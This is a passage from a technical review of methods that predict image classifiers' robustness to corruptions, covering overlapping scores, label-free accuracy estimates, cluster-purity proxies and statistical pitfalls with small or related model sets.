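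Lukasik and colleagues did not use corruption robustness as an outcome, although the dataset contains it. Their test was also fairly easy. Each cell has 24 neighbours that differ from it in one connection, and with a random split, most of the distinct ones are among the networks used for fitting. The method also has to be fitted on networks that have already been trained and attacked, 5,000 in this case, so the combined prediction takes a lot of computation. *Zero-cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* later introduced a score that uses only the initial weights to estimate an upper limit on the loss under attack, but this score is also meant for adversarial robustness.

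Comparing all the networks in a search space isolates the effect of architecture because everything else stays the same, so it cannot show whether a proxy detects the benefit of better augmentation or more training data, which produced many of the largest differences in earlier sections. The networks are also all small and convolutional, with the same overall layout, so the results may not carry over to large transformers.

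The space contains some very weak designs, including cells with no convolution. A score can have a high correlation over the 6,466 networks because it separates weak designs from capable ones, even if it cannot rank the best few hundred. Jung and colleagues tested one trained copy of each architecture per dataset, so some of the small differences among the best networks may come from the random seed.

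## Can a few corruptions, or unlabelled images, stand in for the full test?

A developer can test a network on a few corruptions instead of fifteen, or photograph streets in real fog and estimate the network's accuracy there without labelling the pictures. These shortcuts keep part of the corruption test, whereas shape bias, gradients and scores from untrained networks are used to predict robustness without one. Wenzel and colleagues found that error on other shifted datasets was the best predictor of error under a new shift, so there is reason to expect these shortcuts to predict robustness better than most proxies. Their accuracy depends largely on whether the conditions tested resemble the ones left out.

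### Corruptions that measure the same weakness

If training on Gaussian noise also protects a network from shot noise, a benchmark with both corruptions measures nearly the same weakness twice. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, introduced a score to detect this. For two corruptions $c_1$ and $c_2$, they proceed as follows:

1. Train three networks with the same architecture and settings. One sees only clean images, $m_1$ also sees images with $c_1$, and $m_2$ also sees images with $c_2$.
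2. Test all three on clean images and on images with each corruption.
3. Calculate each network's robustness ratio, $R$, for each corruption.
4. Compare the gain from training on the other corruption with the gain from training on the tested corruption itself.

The overlapping score is

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{clean}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\},$$

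where "clean" marks the network trained only on clean images. Suppose that this network has a ratio of 0.5 under noise, the noise-trained network 0.9 and the blur-trained network 0.7. Blur training then brings half the benefit of noise training. If noise training brings a fifth of the benefit of blur training on blurred images, the score is the average of 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.35. Two identical corruptions score 1. A score of 0 can hide a one-sided relation, because a benefit in one direction and an equal harm in the other cancel out.

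Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The results for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 were very similar. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and all the corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped significantly.

The eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) make up more than half of ImageNet-C. The table shows how five ResNet-50 networks did on these eight, on the other seven, and on two new corruptions, border and obstruction. Border paints the edges of the image a single shade, and obstruction covers a square somewhere in it. Neither overlapped with any ImageNet-C corruption. All figures are errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better.

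| Training | Eight overlapping corruptions | Seven others | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four special training methods helped more on the overlapping corruptions than on the others. ANT's improvement was 21 points on the eight overlapping corruptions and only 5 on the other seven. ANT does better than AugMix on ImageNet-C as a whole, but AugMix would do better if the eight overlapping corruptions had less than a third of the total weight. The same imbalance can make a proxy look better than it is. A measure of reliance on fine detail may correlate well with average accuracy on ImageNet-C because so many of its corruptions destroy fine detail.

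The border and obstruction corruptions show the danger of leaving a type of corruption out of the test. Of the five networks, DeepAugment had the lowest error on ImageNet-C but the highest on both new corruptions. The rank correlation between the networks' average ImageNet-C error and their border error is −0.7. Five networks are too few to establish a general reversal, but they show that even the full ImageNet-C test can be a poor guide to performance when something sticks to the lens.

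### How many kinds of robustness are there?

A small test could replace a large one if robustness scores added little information to clean accuracy and one or two other quantities. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) looked for such quantities across 39 models and 23 robustness metrics, which covered ImageNet-C as well as newly collected photographs, objects in unusual poses and video frames.

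For each metric, they fitted a line predicting it from ImageNet accuracy and kept the residuals. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of metrics that account for most of the remaining variation. In a permutation test that shuffled each metric's values among the models, only the first component explained significantly more variation than expected by chance.

This is encouraging for a shorter test, but it does not establish that only one further kind of robustness exists. With 39 models, weaker components are hard to tell from chance. The component that was found could also be partly an artefact of the straight-line fit, because if several metrics curve with ImageNet accuracy in the same way, the leftover curvature will look like a shared component. The models also differed mainly in size, architecture and training data. Few were trained against one type of corruption,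 as in the noise training that helped networks under noise but harmed them in fog. Including such networks would probably add a component.

A set of models with more varied training gave a different result. A second paper by Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), computed overlapping scores among 40 synthetic corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five corresponded roughly to spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth was a mixture.

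They then measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each corruption, including networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment, ANT and adversarial training. The average correlation between accuracy losses was 0.67 for two corruptions in the same category, but only 0.10 for two in different categories. A developer could therefore drop some corruptions within a category with limited harm, but a network's accuracy loss under blur would be a poor predictor of its loss under a change of colour.

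### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

Laugros and colleagues also used the six categories to design small benchmarks. They drew corruptions at random from a chosen number of categories, the same number from each, and built 1,000 benchmarks of each type. For each benchmark, they correlated the 21 models' average loss of accuracy with their loss on each of five natural test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, sketches, and photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints. The table gives the average correlation over the five test sets.

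| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 6 | 0.67 |
| Three categories | 6 | 0.69 |
| Six categories | 6 | 0.72 |
| Four categories | 12 | 0.72 |
| Six categories | 12 | 0.74 |
| Six categories | 18 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.70 |

Six corruptions from six categories did about as well as all 15 in ImageNet-C and came close to matching twelve from four categories, so variety mattered more than number. The average correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the researchers made the 12-corruption benchmarks less balanced.

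These differences are small for a comparison of 21 models, several of which are specially trained versions of others in the set. A single correlation of 0.70 over 21 models has a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.87. The advantage also varied with the test set. ImageNet-C predicted the loss on ImageNetV2 better than the 18-corruption benchmarks did (0.86 against 0.79), which Laugros and colleagues could not explain. They formed the categories from overlapping scores alone, without consulting the natural test sets, which counts in favour of their method.

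None of the five sets consists of pictures taken in bad weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic corruptions with real ones for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. All their networks had been trained on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries in typical weather. They tested the networks on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, which contains real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored each network by its mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the prediction and the true labelling of a class, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes.

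Average performance on the synthetic corruptions had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with performance on ACDC. The match between individual conditions varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The weak result for brightness is unsurprising because that corruption makes pictures lighter. The fog result is more troubling. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. If these were independent, the correlation between synthetic and real fog would have a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.65, compared with 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

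Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable substitute and that researchers need not photograph such conditions. A correlation of 0.76 leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained, and part of the correlation may come from the models' general ability, since the analysis does not control for performance on clean images.

The figures do not apply to image classification, because a segmentation network has to outline distant cars and pedestrians, which real fog hides more than near ones, while a classifier often has to name one large object in the foreground. The warning about names still applies, because the same programs generate the fog and snow in ImageNet-C. A classifier's accuracy in synthetic fog is not evidence of its accuracy in real fog until somebody has compared the two using photographs of real fog.

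### Effective invariance

Photographs of real fog are easy to collect but expensive to label. Several methods therefore try to judge a classifier from its answers alone.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, check whether a network gives the same answer after a harmless change to the picture. They rotate each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, or remove its colour. Let $\hat p$ be the network's confidence in its answer on the original, meaning the probability it gives to its top class, and $\hat p_t$ its confidence on the altered copy. Effective invariance is

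$$\mathrm{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\hat p\,\hat p_t}&\text{if both answers are the same class}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a network classifies a foggy photograph as "bus" with confidence 0.9 and its rotated copy as "bus" with confidence 0.4, the photograph's score is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. If it classifies the copy as "train", the score is 0. The network's score is the average over all images.

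Deng and colleagues compared this score with accuracy for 150 ImageNet models on eight test sets. For rotation, the Pearson correlation between the score and logit-transformed accuracy was at least 0.90 on every set. Much of this correlation comes from confidence. A more standard measure of the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities had a correlation of −0.86 with accuracy on clean images but only −0.17 on ImageNet-R.

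Only one of the eight sets contains a corruption, Gaussian blur at the highest severity. On that set, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.91 for the two kinds of change, but most models with ordinary training had low accuracy and scattered widely. The trend was clear mainly among models trained on more data, so the correlation partly reflects a difference between these groups. The main results also do not hold clean accuracy fixed.

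Within each of the three models tested on all of ImageNet-C, invariance and accuracy had a correlation above 0.93. Severity alone could produce most of this correlation, since heavier corruption lowers both. Such a correlation helps to find the conditions in which a network performs poorly, but not to choose between networks.

Effective invariance can rank networks only if tolerance of rotation or colour loss is related to accuracy in the same way for all of them. Deng and colleagues point out that this fails for networks designed to be insensitive to rotation. Such networks would score high even if they classified foggy images poorly. The networks' confidence must also be comparable, but confidence, like gradients, depends on the scale of the class scores.

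### Thresholded confidence

Converting an effective invariance score into an accuracy requires a line fitted to labelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate accuracy directly. Their method, average thresholded confidence, sets a threshold $t$ so that the share of labelled clean images with confidence below $t$ equals the network's error rate on those images. The estimated accuracy on new images is the share with confidence above $t$.

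Take a network that classifies eight of ten clean images correctly, with these confidences on the ten:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50

A threshold of 0.7 leaves two images below it, as many as the network got wrong, though not necessarily the same two. On ten foggy photographs the confidences are:

0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.82, 0.75, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40

Six of the ten confidences exceed the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is 60%. Averaging the confidences would give 71.5%, which is too high if the network is overconfident in fog.

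The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three estimates of a DenseNet-121's accuracy. All three use confidences calibrated on clean images. The method in the middle column trains a second network with a different random seed and estimates accuracy as the share of images on which the two networks agree. Living-17 is a set of animal classes built from ImageNet. In the last Living-17 row, the test animals belong to the same broad classes as the training animals but to subgroups absent from the training data.

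| Test images | Average confidence | Agreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic corruptions | 11.9 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

An estimate with an average error of 2.5 points can show an operator that fog has cut accuracy from 76% to 50%, but it can't separate networks as close as PolyNet and DeiT-tiny, which differed by 1.3 points on corrupted images. The error also depends on how the estimate is calculated. Calibration lowered the error for the version in the table. But when Garg and colleagues tried a version based on entropy, which takes all the predicted probabilities into account, calibration raised the error on corrupted ImageNet images from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

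The method assumes that the share of images above the threshold still equals the share of correct answers under the new condition. The new animal subgroups break this assumption because the network is often confident and wrong about them. Corruption tests are a fairly favourable case, since a corrupted copy of a test set has the same objects and mix of classes as the original. Photographs from a real foggy road may differ in both.

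Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the classifier or the shift, no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images correctly in every case. This is because the same images are compatible with more than one set of true labels. For example, if a network classifies a hundred blurred animals as huskies, its accuracy is 100% if they are all huskies and zero if they are all wolves, but its outputs are the same.

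### Agreement between pairs of networks

The estimates above use a network alone or with one twin. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses a collection of networks. It builds on the finding of Miller and colleagues that clean and shifted accuracy often lie on a straight line after the probit transformation, though drawing that line requires labels for the shifted images. Baek and colleagues found that agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, often follows almost the same line and can be measured without labels.

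For fog on CIFAR-10-C, the line for accuracy had a slope of 0.83 and an intercept of −0.23, and the line for agreement had 0.87 and −0.24. Both fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99. The match is specific to neural networks; among random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other older methods, agreement had a different slope and intercept from accuracy. Baek and colleagues do not know why neural networks behave this way.

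The example network, which has 80% accuracy on clean images, illustrates the simpler version of the method. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of clean images and 75% of foggy ones, and another pair agrees on 70% and 48%. In probit units, these are the points (1.28, 0.67) and (0.52, −0.05), and the line through them has a slope of 0.96 and an intercept of −0.55. The example network's clean accuracy is 0.84 in probit units, which the line maps to 0.25, or a predicted accuracy of 60% in fog.

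This version gives every network with 80% clean accuracy the same estimate, so it cannot detect effective robustness at all. The fuller version, ALine-D, also uses each network's own agreement with the others. If $z_i$ is the unknown shifted accuracy of network $i$ in probit units and $a$ is the slope of the agreement line, each pair of networks gives an equation

$$\frac{z_i+z_j}{2}=\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{agr}^{\text{shifted}}_{ij}\big)+a\left[\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_i)+\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_j)}{2}-\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{agr}^{\text{clean}}_{ij}\big)\right],$$

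where "agr" is agreement and "acc" is clean accuracy. Three networks give three equations for three unknowns, and larger collections give more equations than unknowns, which least squares can handle. A developer with only one network can use copies saved at different points in its training, although the estimates are then somewhat less accurate.

On CIFAR-10-C, ALine-D's accuracy estimates had an average error of 1.5 points for fog, 1.3 for snow and 0.4 for saturation. Thresholded confidence did nearly as well, with errors of 1.8, 1.3 and 0.7, but it was unreliable for networks with low accuracy on the corrupted images. Clean accuracy is already a good predictor for these three corruptions. It is a poor predictor for Gaussian noise, where the agreement line should also fit poorly.

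Neither line fit well on two sets of natural images. For tissue scans from different hospitals, the $R^2$ was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The average error of ALine-D rose to 5.5 points on the tissue scans and 5.0 points on wildlife camera images. Thresholded confidence had a larger error, about 12 points on each. The advantage of ALine-D is that a user can see from the scatter of the agreement points that the line fits poorly before trusting the estimate. But this check could miss a case where fog led every network in the collection to the same wrong answer, because agreement would stay high while accuracy fell.

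Shared mistakes are a particular concern for networks that began as copies of one large pretrained model. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to these networks.

### Newer methods and the value of a few labels

Comparisons among these methods have been hard to interpret. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ODP-Bench* that earlier papers used inconsistent protocols and that most covered few kinds of real shift. Their common benchmark includes most of the widely used shifted datasets and the existing practical methods.

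*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) measures the variety of classes among a network's answers as well as its confidence. Heavy noise can lead a network to give the same few answers to almost every image, with high confidence. The lack of variety is then a sign of errors that average confidence misses. Scores that combine both measures tracked accuracy best in the paper's tests, which included ImageNet-C. Using variety this way assumes that the real images are varied too, since a network should give mostly one answer if the camera records only buses.

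Labelling a small random sample is often better than any of these. If a classifier's accuracy is near 60%, 240 labelled images estimate it with an average error of about 2.5 points. Thresholded confidence achieved the same error on ImageNet-C, but a labelled sample requires no assumption about the shift. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) combines a labelled sample with a larger unlabelled one to estimate the performance of several models at once. Even a few labels can show that an estimate made without them is badly wrong.

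### Corruptions for which there are no images

Confidence and agreement can be used to estimate accuracy under a corruption only when the developer has images with that corruption. *STAMP* (2026) addresses the harder problem of predicting generalization without data from the new condition. *Practical Assessment of Generalization Performance Robustness for Deep Networks via Contrastive Examples* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an older candidate, ContRE, which needs only the labelled training images. ContRE is the network's accuracy on those images after RandAugment has altered them with randomly chosen operations, such as rotation and colour changes. The random choice makes it harder for a network to score well by memorising the altered images.

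The rank correlation between this accuracy and accuracy on ordinary test images was 0.97 on each of CIFAR-10 (14 networks), CIFAR-100 (14) and ImageNet (27). With accuracy on the unaltered training images held fixed, the correlations were still 0.94, 0.96 and 0.77, respectively. But in one set of trials, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.98 depending on the number and strength of the operations.

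These results do not show that ContRE predicts corruption robustness, because it was tested as a predictor of clean accuracy. ContRE might still help predict robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts, since some RandAugment operations, such as changes in contrast and brightness, closely resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C. Because of this overlap, a fair test would have to use corruptions unlike any of the operations, such as noise or the border and obstruction corruptions. It would also have to hold clean accuracy fixed.

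## How can a small set of models or corruptions mislead?

Ho and colleagues tested their clustering proxy on only twelve ImageNet networks, but they published each network's results. Readers can therefore recalculate the correlation and see how much it depends on the choice of networks.

### Clustering clean images

A network's last layer computes class scores from a list of numbers called the image's features. If the features of clean images form compact, separate groups by class, a corruption should have to move an image's features further before the network misclassifies it. Ho and colleagues illustrated this with ten classes under increasingly strong brightness changes. The groups merged in AlexNet but stayed separate in the transformer DeiT-small.

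The proxy takes four steps:

1. Remove the network's last layer and record the features of the clean ImageNet test images.
2. Sort the images into clusters by their features alone, without using the labels. K-means does this by choosing $K$ centres so that the images lie as close as possible, in total squared distance, to the centre of their own cluster.
3. Compute the purity of the clusters, which is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster.
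4. Divide the purity by the network's clean accuracy.

For clusters $S_k$, classes $\ell$ and $N$ images, purity is

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\max_{\ell}|S_k\cap \ell|.$$

If one cluster holds four cats and a dog, and another holds three dogs and two cats, the purity is 7/10, because seven of the ten images belong to the most common class in their cluster. AlexNet has a K-means purity of 18.4% and a clean accuracy of 56.4%, so its proxy value, purity divided by clean accuracy, is 0.33. DeiT-small's is 0.87.

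Ho and colleagues' second clustering method, the minimum cost multicut, links every pair of images and then cuts links between images whose features differ. The number of clusters is not set in advance, which makes the method's purity hard to interpret, because putting every image in its own cluster would give 100%. DeiT-tiny has a multicut purity of 91.9% but scores only 33.0% on a stricter measure that matches each class with a single cluster.

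K-means purity had an $R^2$ of 0.83 with the robustness ratio, which was the outcome. The headline $R^2$ of 0.87 came from multiplying the two purities and dividing once by clean accuracy. This was the best of seven measures, and the others ranged from 0.27 to 0.83. The weakest compared distances between images of the same class with distances between images of different classes. That comparison is close to the idea behind the proxy, so its low $R^2$ is some evidence against the explanation for the correlation, though not against the correlation itself.

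### Three weak networks

Ho and colleagues did not compare their proxy with clean accuracy. The following figures are new calculations from their published results for each network. Partial correlations hold clean accuracy fixed, and brackets give 95% intervals, calculated as if the networks were independent.

| Measure | $R^2$, all 12 | $R^2$, without AlexNet and the VGGs | Partial correlation, all 12 | Partial correlation, without AlexNet and the VGGs |
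|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.71 | 0.46 | – | – |
| K-means purity | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.64 (0.07 to 0.90) | 0.29 (−0.52 to 0.83) |
| Both purities | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.82 (0.42 to 0.95) | 0.64 (−0.12 to 0.93) |

Clean accuracy alone accounts for 71% of the variation, so most of the headline figure can be explained without clustering. Much of the rest depends on three old networks. AlexNet, VGG-11 and VGG-16 have robustness ratios between 0.36 and 0.41, while the other nine networks have ratios of at least 0.52. They account for 57% of the variation in the outcome, so any measure that separates them from later designs will get a respectable $R^2$. Without these three, K-means purity is hardly a better predictor than clean accuracy.

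The rankings show a similar pattern. Clean accuracy orders 56 of the 66 pairs of networks correctly, K-means purity 59 and the headline measure 57. All three measures correctly order the 30 pairs that include AlexNet or a VGG. For someone choosing a modern network, the relevant pairs are the other 36, of which the measures order 26, 29 and 27 correctly. K-means purity ranks the networks best but does not have the highest $R^2$.

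K-means purity predicts the robustness ratio of a network left out of the fit better than clean accuracy does, with a typical error of 0.050 against 0.083. Much of that gap comes from AlexNet, whose clean accuracy is so far below the rest that the line fitted to the other networks predicts its ratio badly. Over those eleven networks, purity still has the smaller error, at 0.051 against 0.063.

Some of the individual networks are informative too. Four have nearly the same clean accuracy, between 73.5% and 74.6%:

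| Network | K-means purity ÷ clean accuracy | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BNInception | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| NASNet-A-Mobile | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| DeiT-tiny | 0.81 | 0.63 |

K-means purity distinguishes DeiT-tiny from the other models, which clean accuracy could not do. But ResNet-50, with a clean accuracy of 76.0%, has a purity of 0.77 and a robustness ratio of only 0.52, the same ratio as BNInception. The proxy's success does not come only from the transformers, since purity has a partial correlation of 0.56 among the ten convolutional networks, though the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.89.

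The design of the proxy raises a separate worry, because Ho and colleagues divided both the proxy and the outcome by clean accuracy. Two unrelated quantities can become correlated when they share a denominator. If $v_p$, $v_c$ and $v_a$ are the standard deviations of purity, corrupted accuracy and clean accuracy, each divided by its mean, then three unrelated quantities would give the two ratios a correlation of roughly

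$$\frac{v_a^2}{\sqrt{(v_p^2+v_a^2)(v_c^2+v_a^2)}}.$$

Here $v_a$ is 0.09, against 0.32 for purity and 0.26 for corrupted accuracy, so the formula gives a correlation of about 0.09, far below the observed 0.91. The shared denominator therefore does not explain the observed correlation. Even without any division, purity has an $R^2$ of 0.90 with accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 0.81 for clean accuracy. A shared denominator could matter a great deal in a set of models whose clean accuracy varies widely.

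The number of features in the last layer also correlates with the robustness ratio across these networks (Spearman −0.73), although there is no plausible reason for it to predict robustness. Networks with fewer features appear more robust because AlexNet and the VGGs have 4,096 each, while the two transformers have 192 and 384. The relation reverses within DeiT, the only family whose members differ in this number. DeiT-small has twice as many features as DeiT-tiny and is more robust. K-means purity has a much stronger Spearman correlation, 0.92, but with only twelve networks, a design detail such as the feature count can easily be mistaken for a proxy.

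Cluster purity may well add something to clean accuracy, but twelve networks are too few to show how much. An interval from 0.07 to 0.90 includes both negligible and very large improvements. Later evidence on related measures is discouraging. Chou and colleagues found that clean accuracy was the best predictor on CIFAR-10-C, even though their candidates included a close relative of cluster purity, which compares the spread of features within classes with the spread between them. Clean accuracy ranged only from 88% to 95% among their networks, which should have given other measures a good chance to beat it.

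### The best of twenty useless proxies

Suppose that a researcher tests 20 proxies that have nothing to do with robustness or with one another. Each has a 5% chance of reaching $p<0.05$. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64.$$

When 20 useless proxies are tested, the chance that at least one reaches $p<0.05$ is the same with 12 models as with 1,000, but the lucky correlation is larger when there are fewer models. With 12 independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in absolute value to reach $p<0.05$, and the best of the 20 proxies typically has a correlation of about 0.61. With 100 models, the typical best is about 0.21, which few people would publish as a promising proxy.

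A simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of proxies tried. For 20 proxies and 12 models, this raises the necessary correlation from 0.58 to about 0.78. K-means purity is well above that, so chance among many attempts cannot explain its correlation with robustness. But clean accuracy also exceeds it, with a correlation of 0.84, so a proxy needs to be tested for its improvement over clean accuracy. On that test, the partial correlation for K-means purity has a $p$ of about 0.03, which is not significant after correcting for the seven measures in the paper. The partial correlation for the headline measure has a $p$ of about 0.002 and remains significant.

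Counting attempts is harder than this suggests, because published papers rarely list everything the researchers tried. Researchers can also make many attempts with a single proxy by varying the layer from which they take features, the number of clusters, the severity of the corruptions, the outcome score or a parameter such as the frequency weight in I-ASIDE. Versions of one measure usually give similar results, so 20 of them produce fewer false successes than 20 unrelated proxies would, and the correction above is too strict for them. A permutation test on the best result of the search accounts for this similarity if the researcher includes every version tried.

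### Models that are relatives

All these calculations treat each model as a separate piece of evidence, but related models count for fewer than their number, as the 33 mixtures of CLIP weights did. The effect is easy to estimate when every family has the same size. Let $n$ be the number of models, $k$ the number in each family, and $\rho_m$ and $\rho_y$ the correlations between members of one family in the proxy and in robustness. For a useless proxy, the models are worth roughly

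$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_m\rho_y}$$

independent ones. Take 48 models in 12 families of four, with $\rho_m=\rho_y=0.9$. They are worth about 14. If a researcher applies the usual test for 48 independent models, a useless proxy will pass it about a third of the time instead of one time in twenty. A real correlation also becomes much less certain. With 48 independent models, a correlation of 0.5 has an interval from 0.25 to 0.69, and with 14 it runs from −0.04 to 0.81.

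The formula depends on both correlations. If related models resemble each other in robustness but not in the proxy, $\rho_m$ is zero and there is no false precision. Stable properties such as network size or training data are dangerous candidates partly because they are nearly identical within a family, which makes the false precision greatest.

The 12 networks in Ho and colleagues' set come from only nine named families, because the set includes two VGGs, two ResNets and two DeiTs. If each pair counted as one network, a partial correlation of 0.64 would have an interval from −0.11 to 0.93, which includes zero. The interval for the headline measure would be 0.26 to 0.97. Even nine may overstate the number of independent networks, since several of the remaining designs are partly based on one another.

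All 12 networks were trained on ImageNet. This shared training cannot produce a correlation among them, because it raises or lowers all their scores together, but it limits the conclusion to networks trained on ImageNet.

Climate scientists face the same problem when they look for features of the present climate that predict how strongly each climate model will warm, because they have only a few dozen models, many derived from the same earlier models. Caldwell, Bretherton and colleagues (2014) automated the search for such predictors in *Statistical significance of climate sensitivity predictors obtained by data mining*. They warn that a large correlation does not by itself prove predictive skill, and that ignoring the dependence between models gives misleading results. Pennell (2009), in *On the effective number of climate models*, had already questioned whether the models are independent,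 because some share parts of their code. Researchers who study image classifiers have an advantage, because they can train new ones from scratch far more easily than anyone can build a new climate model.

### Corruptions that resemble the training images

A study with hundreds of independent networks can still mislead if its corruptions are few and alike. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations used in training to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. But ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, and an augmentation can fit those 15 even if it includes none of them.

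In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks were each trained with one type of augmentation and tested on images with motion blur, which none of them had seen in training. Those trained on shifted, sheared or rotated images did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour changes did no better. The training method overlays several altered copies of an image, and a few slightly shifted copies overlaid this way look like a blur.

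To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues introduced the minimal sample distance:

1. Train a network with only standard augmentation, and use its last hidden layer to turn images into features $\hat f$.
2. Describe any transformation $t$, whether an augmentation or a corruption, by the average change it makes to the features of a fixed sample of images, $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)]$.
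3. Average $f$ over 100 random instances of the corruption.
4. Draw 100,000 random instances of the augmentation and find the distance from that average to the nearest one.

In symbols, with $\mathbb{A}$ for the sampled augmentations,

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Suppose there are only two features, a corruption moves images by (2, 0) on average, and three sampled augmentations move them by (0, 1), (0, 3) and (1.9, 0.1). The minimal sample distance is 0.14, the distance between the corruption and the third augmentation. The distance between the corruption and the average augmentation is 1.93.

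A second experiment motivated the choice of the nearest augmentation over the average one. Networks trained on images with either impulse noise or motion blur, in varying proportions, were tested on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise. A network seems to need only a few similar examples, so a broad augmentation scheme can protect against several corruptions at once.

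The main test used 512 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each subset of nine image transformations (five geometric and four colour). The Spearman correlation between the minimal sample distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was a clear exception, perhaps because it varies so much between images that an average describes it badly.

The 512 networks differ only in which of nine transformations they were trained with, so they amount to fewer than 512 independent pieces of evidence. For impulse noise, much of the pattern comes from including solarize, which creates bright pixels as the noise does. The design is still stronger than a comparison of published networks. Every transformation appears equally often with and without each of the others, and the architecture never changes, so the experiment supports the claim that similar augmentations cause the lower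 error.

### New corruptions, smaller gains

If augmentations help because they resemble the test corruptions, they should help less on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obstructions, and used a distance measure to pick the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a normally trained ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new set, ImageNet-C̄, as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the augmentations performed.

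The table shows by how many percentage points each training method lowered the error relative to the normally trained network. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images.

| Training | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65 |
| Ordinary and stylized images | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13 |
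| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60 |
| ANT (learned noise) | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C̄ AugMix keeps most of its gain while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. The methods' ranking changes less than their gains do. The Spearman correlation between errors on the two benchmarks is 0.88, including the normally trained network. A proxy that ranks these eight methods well on ImageNet-C would therefore probably rank them fairly well on ImageNet-C̄, but it would seriously overestimate the benefit of the noise-based ones.

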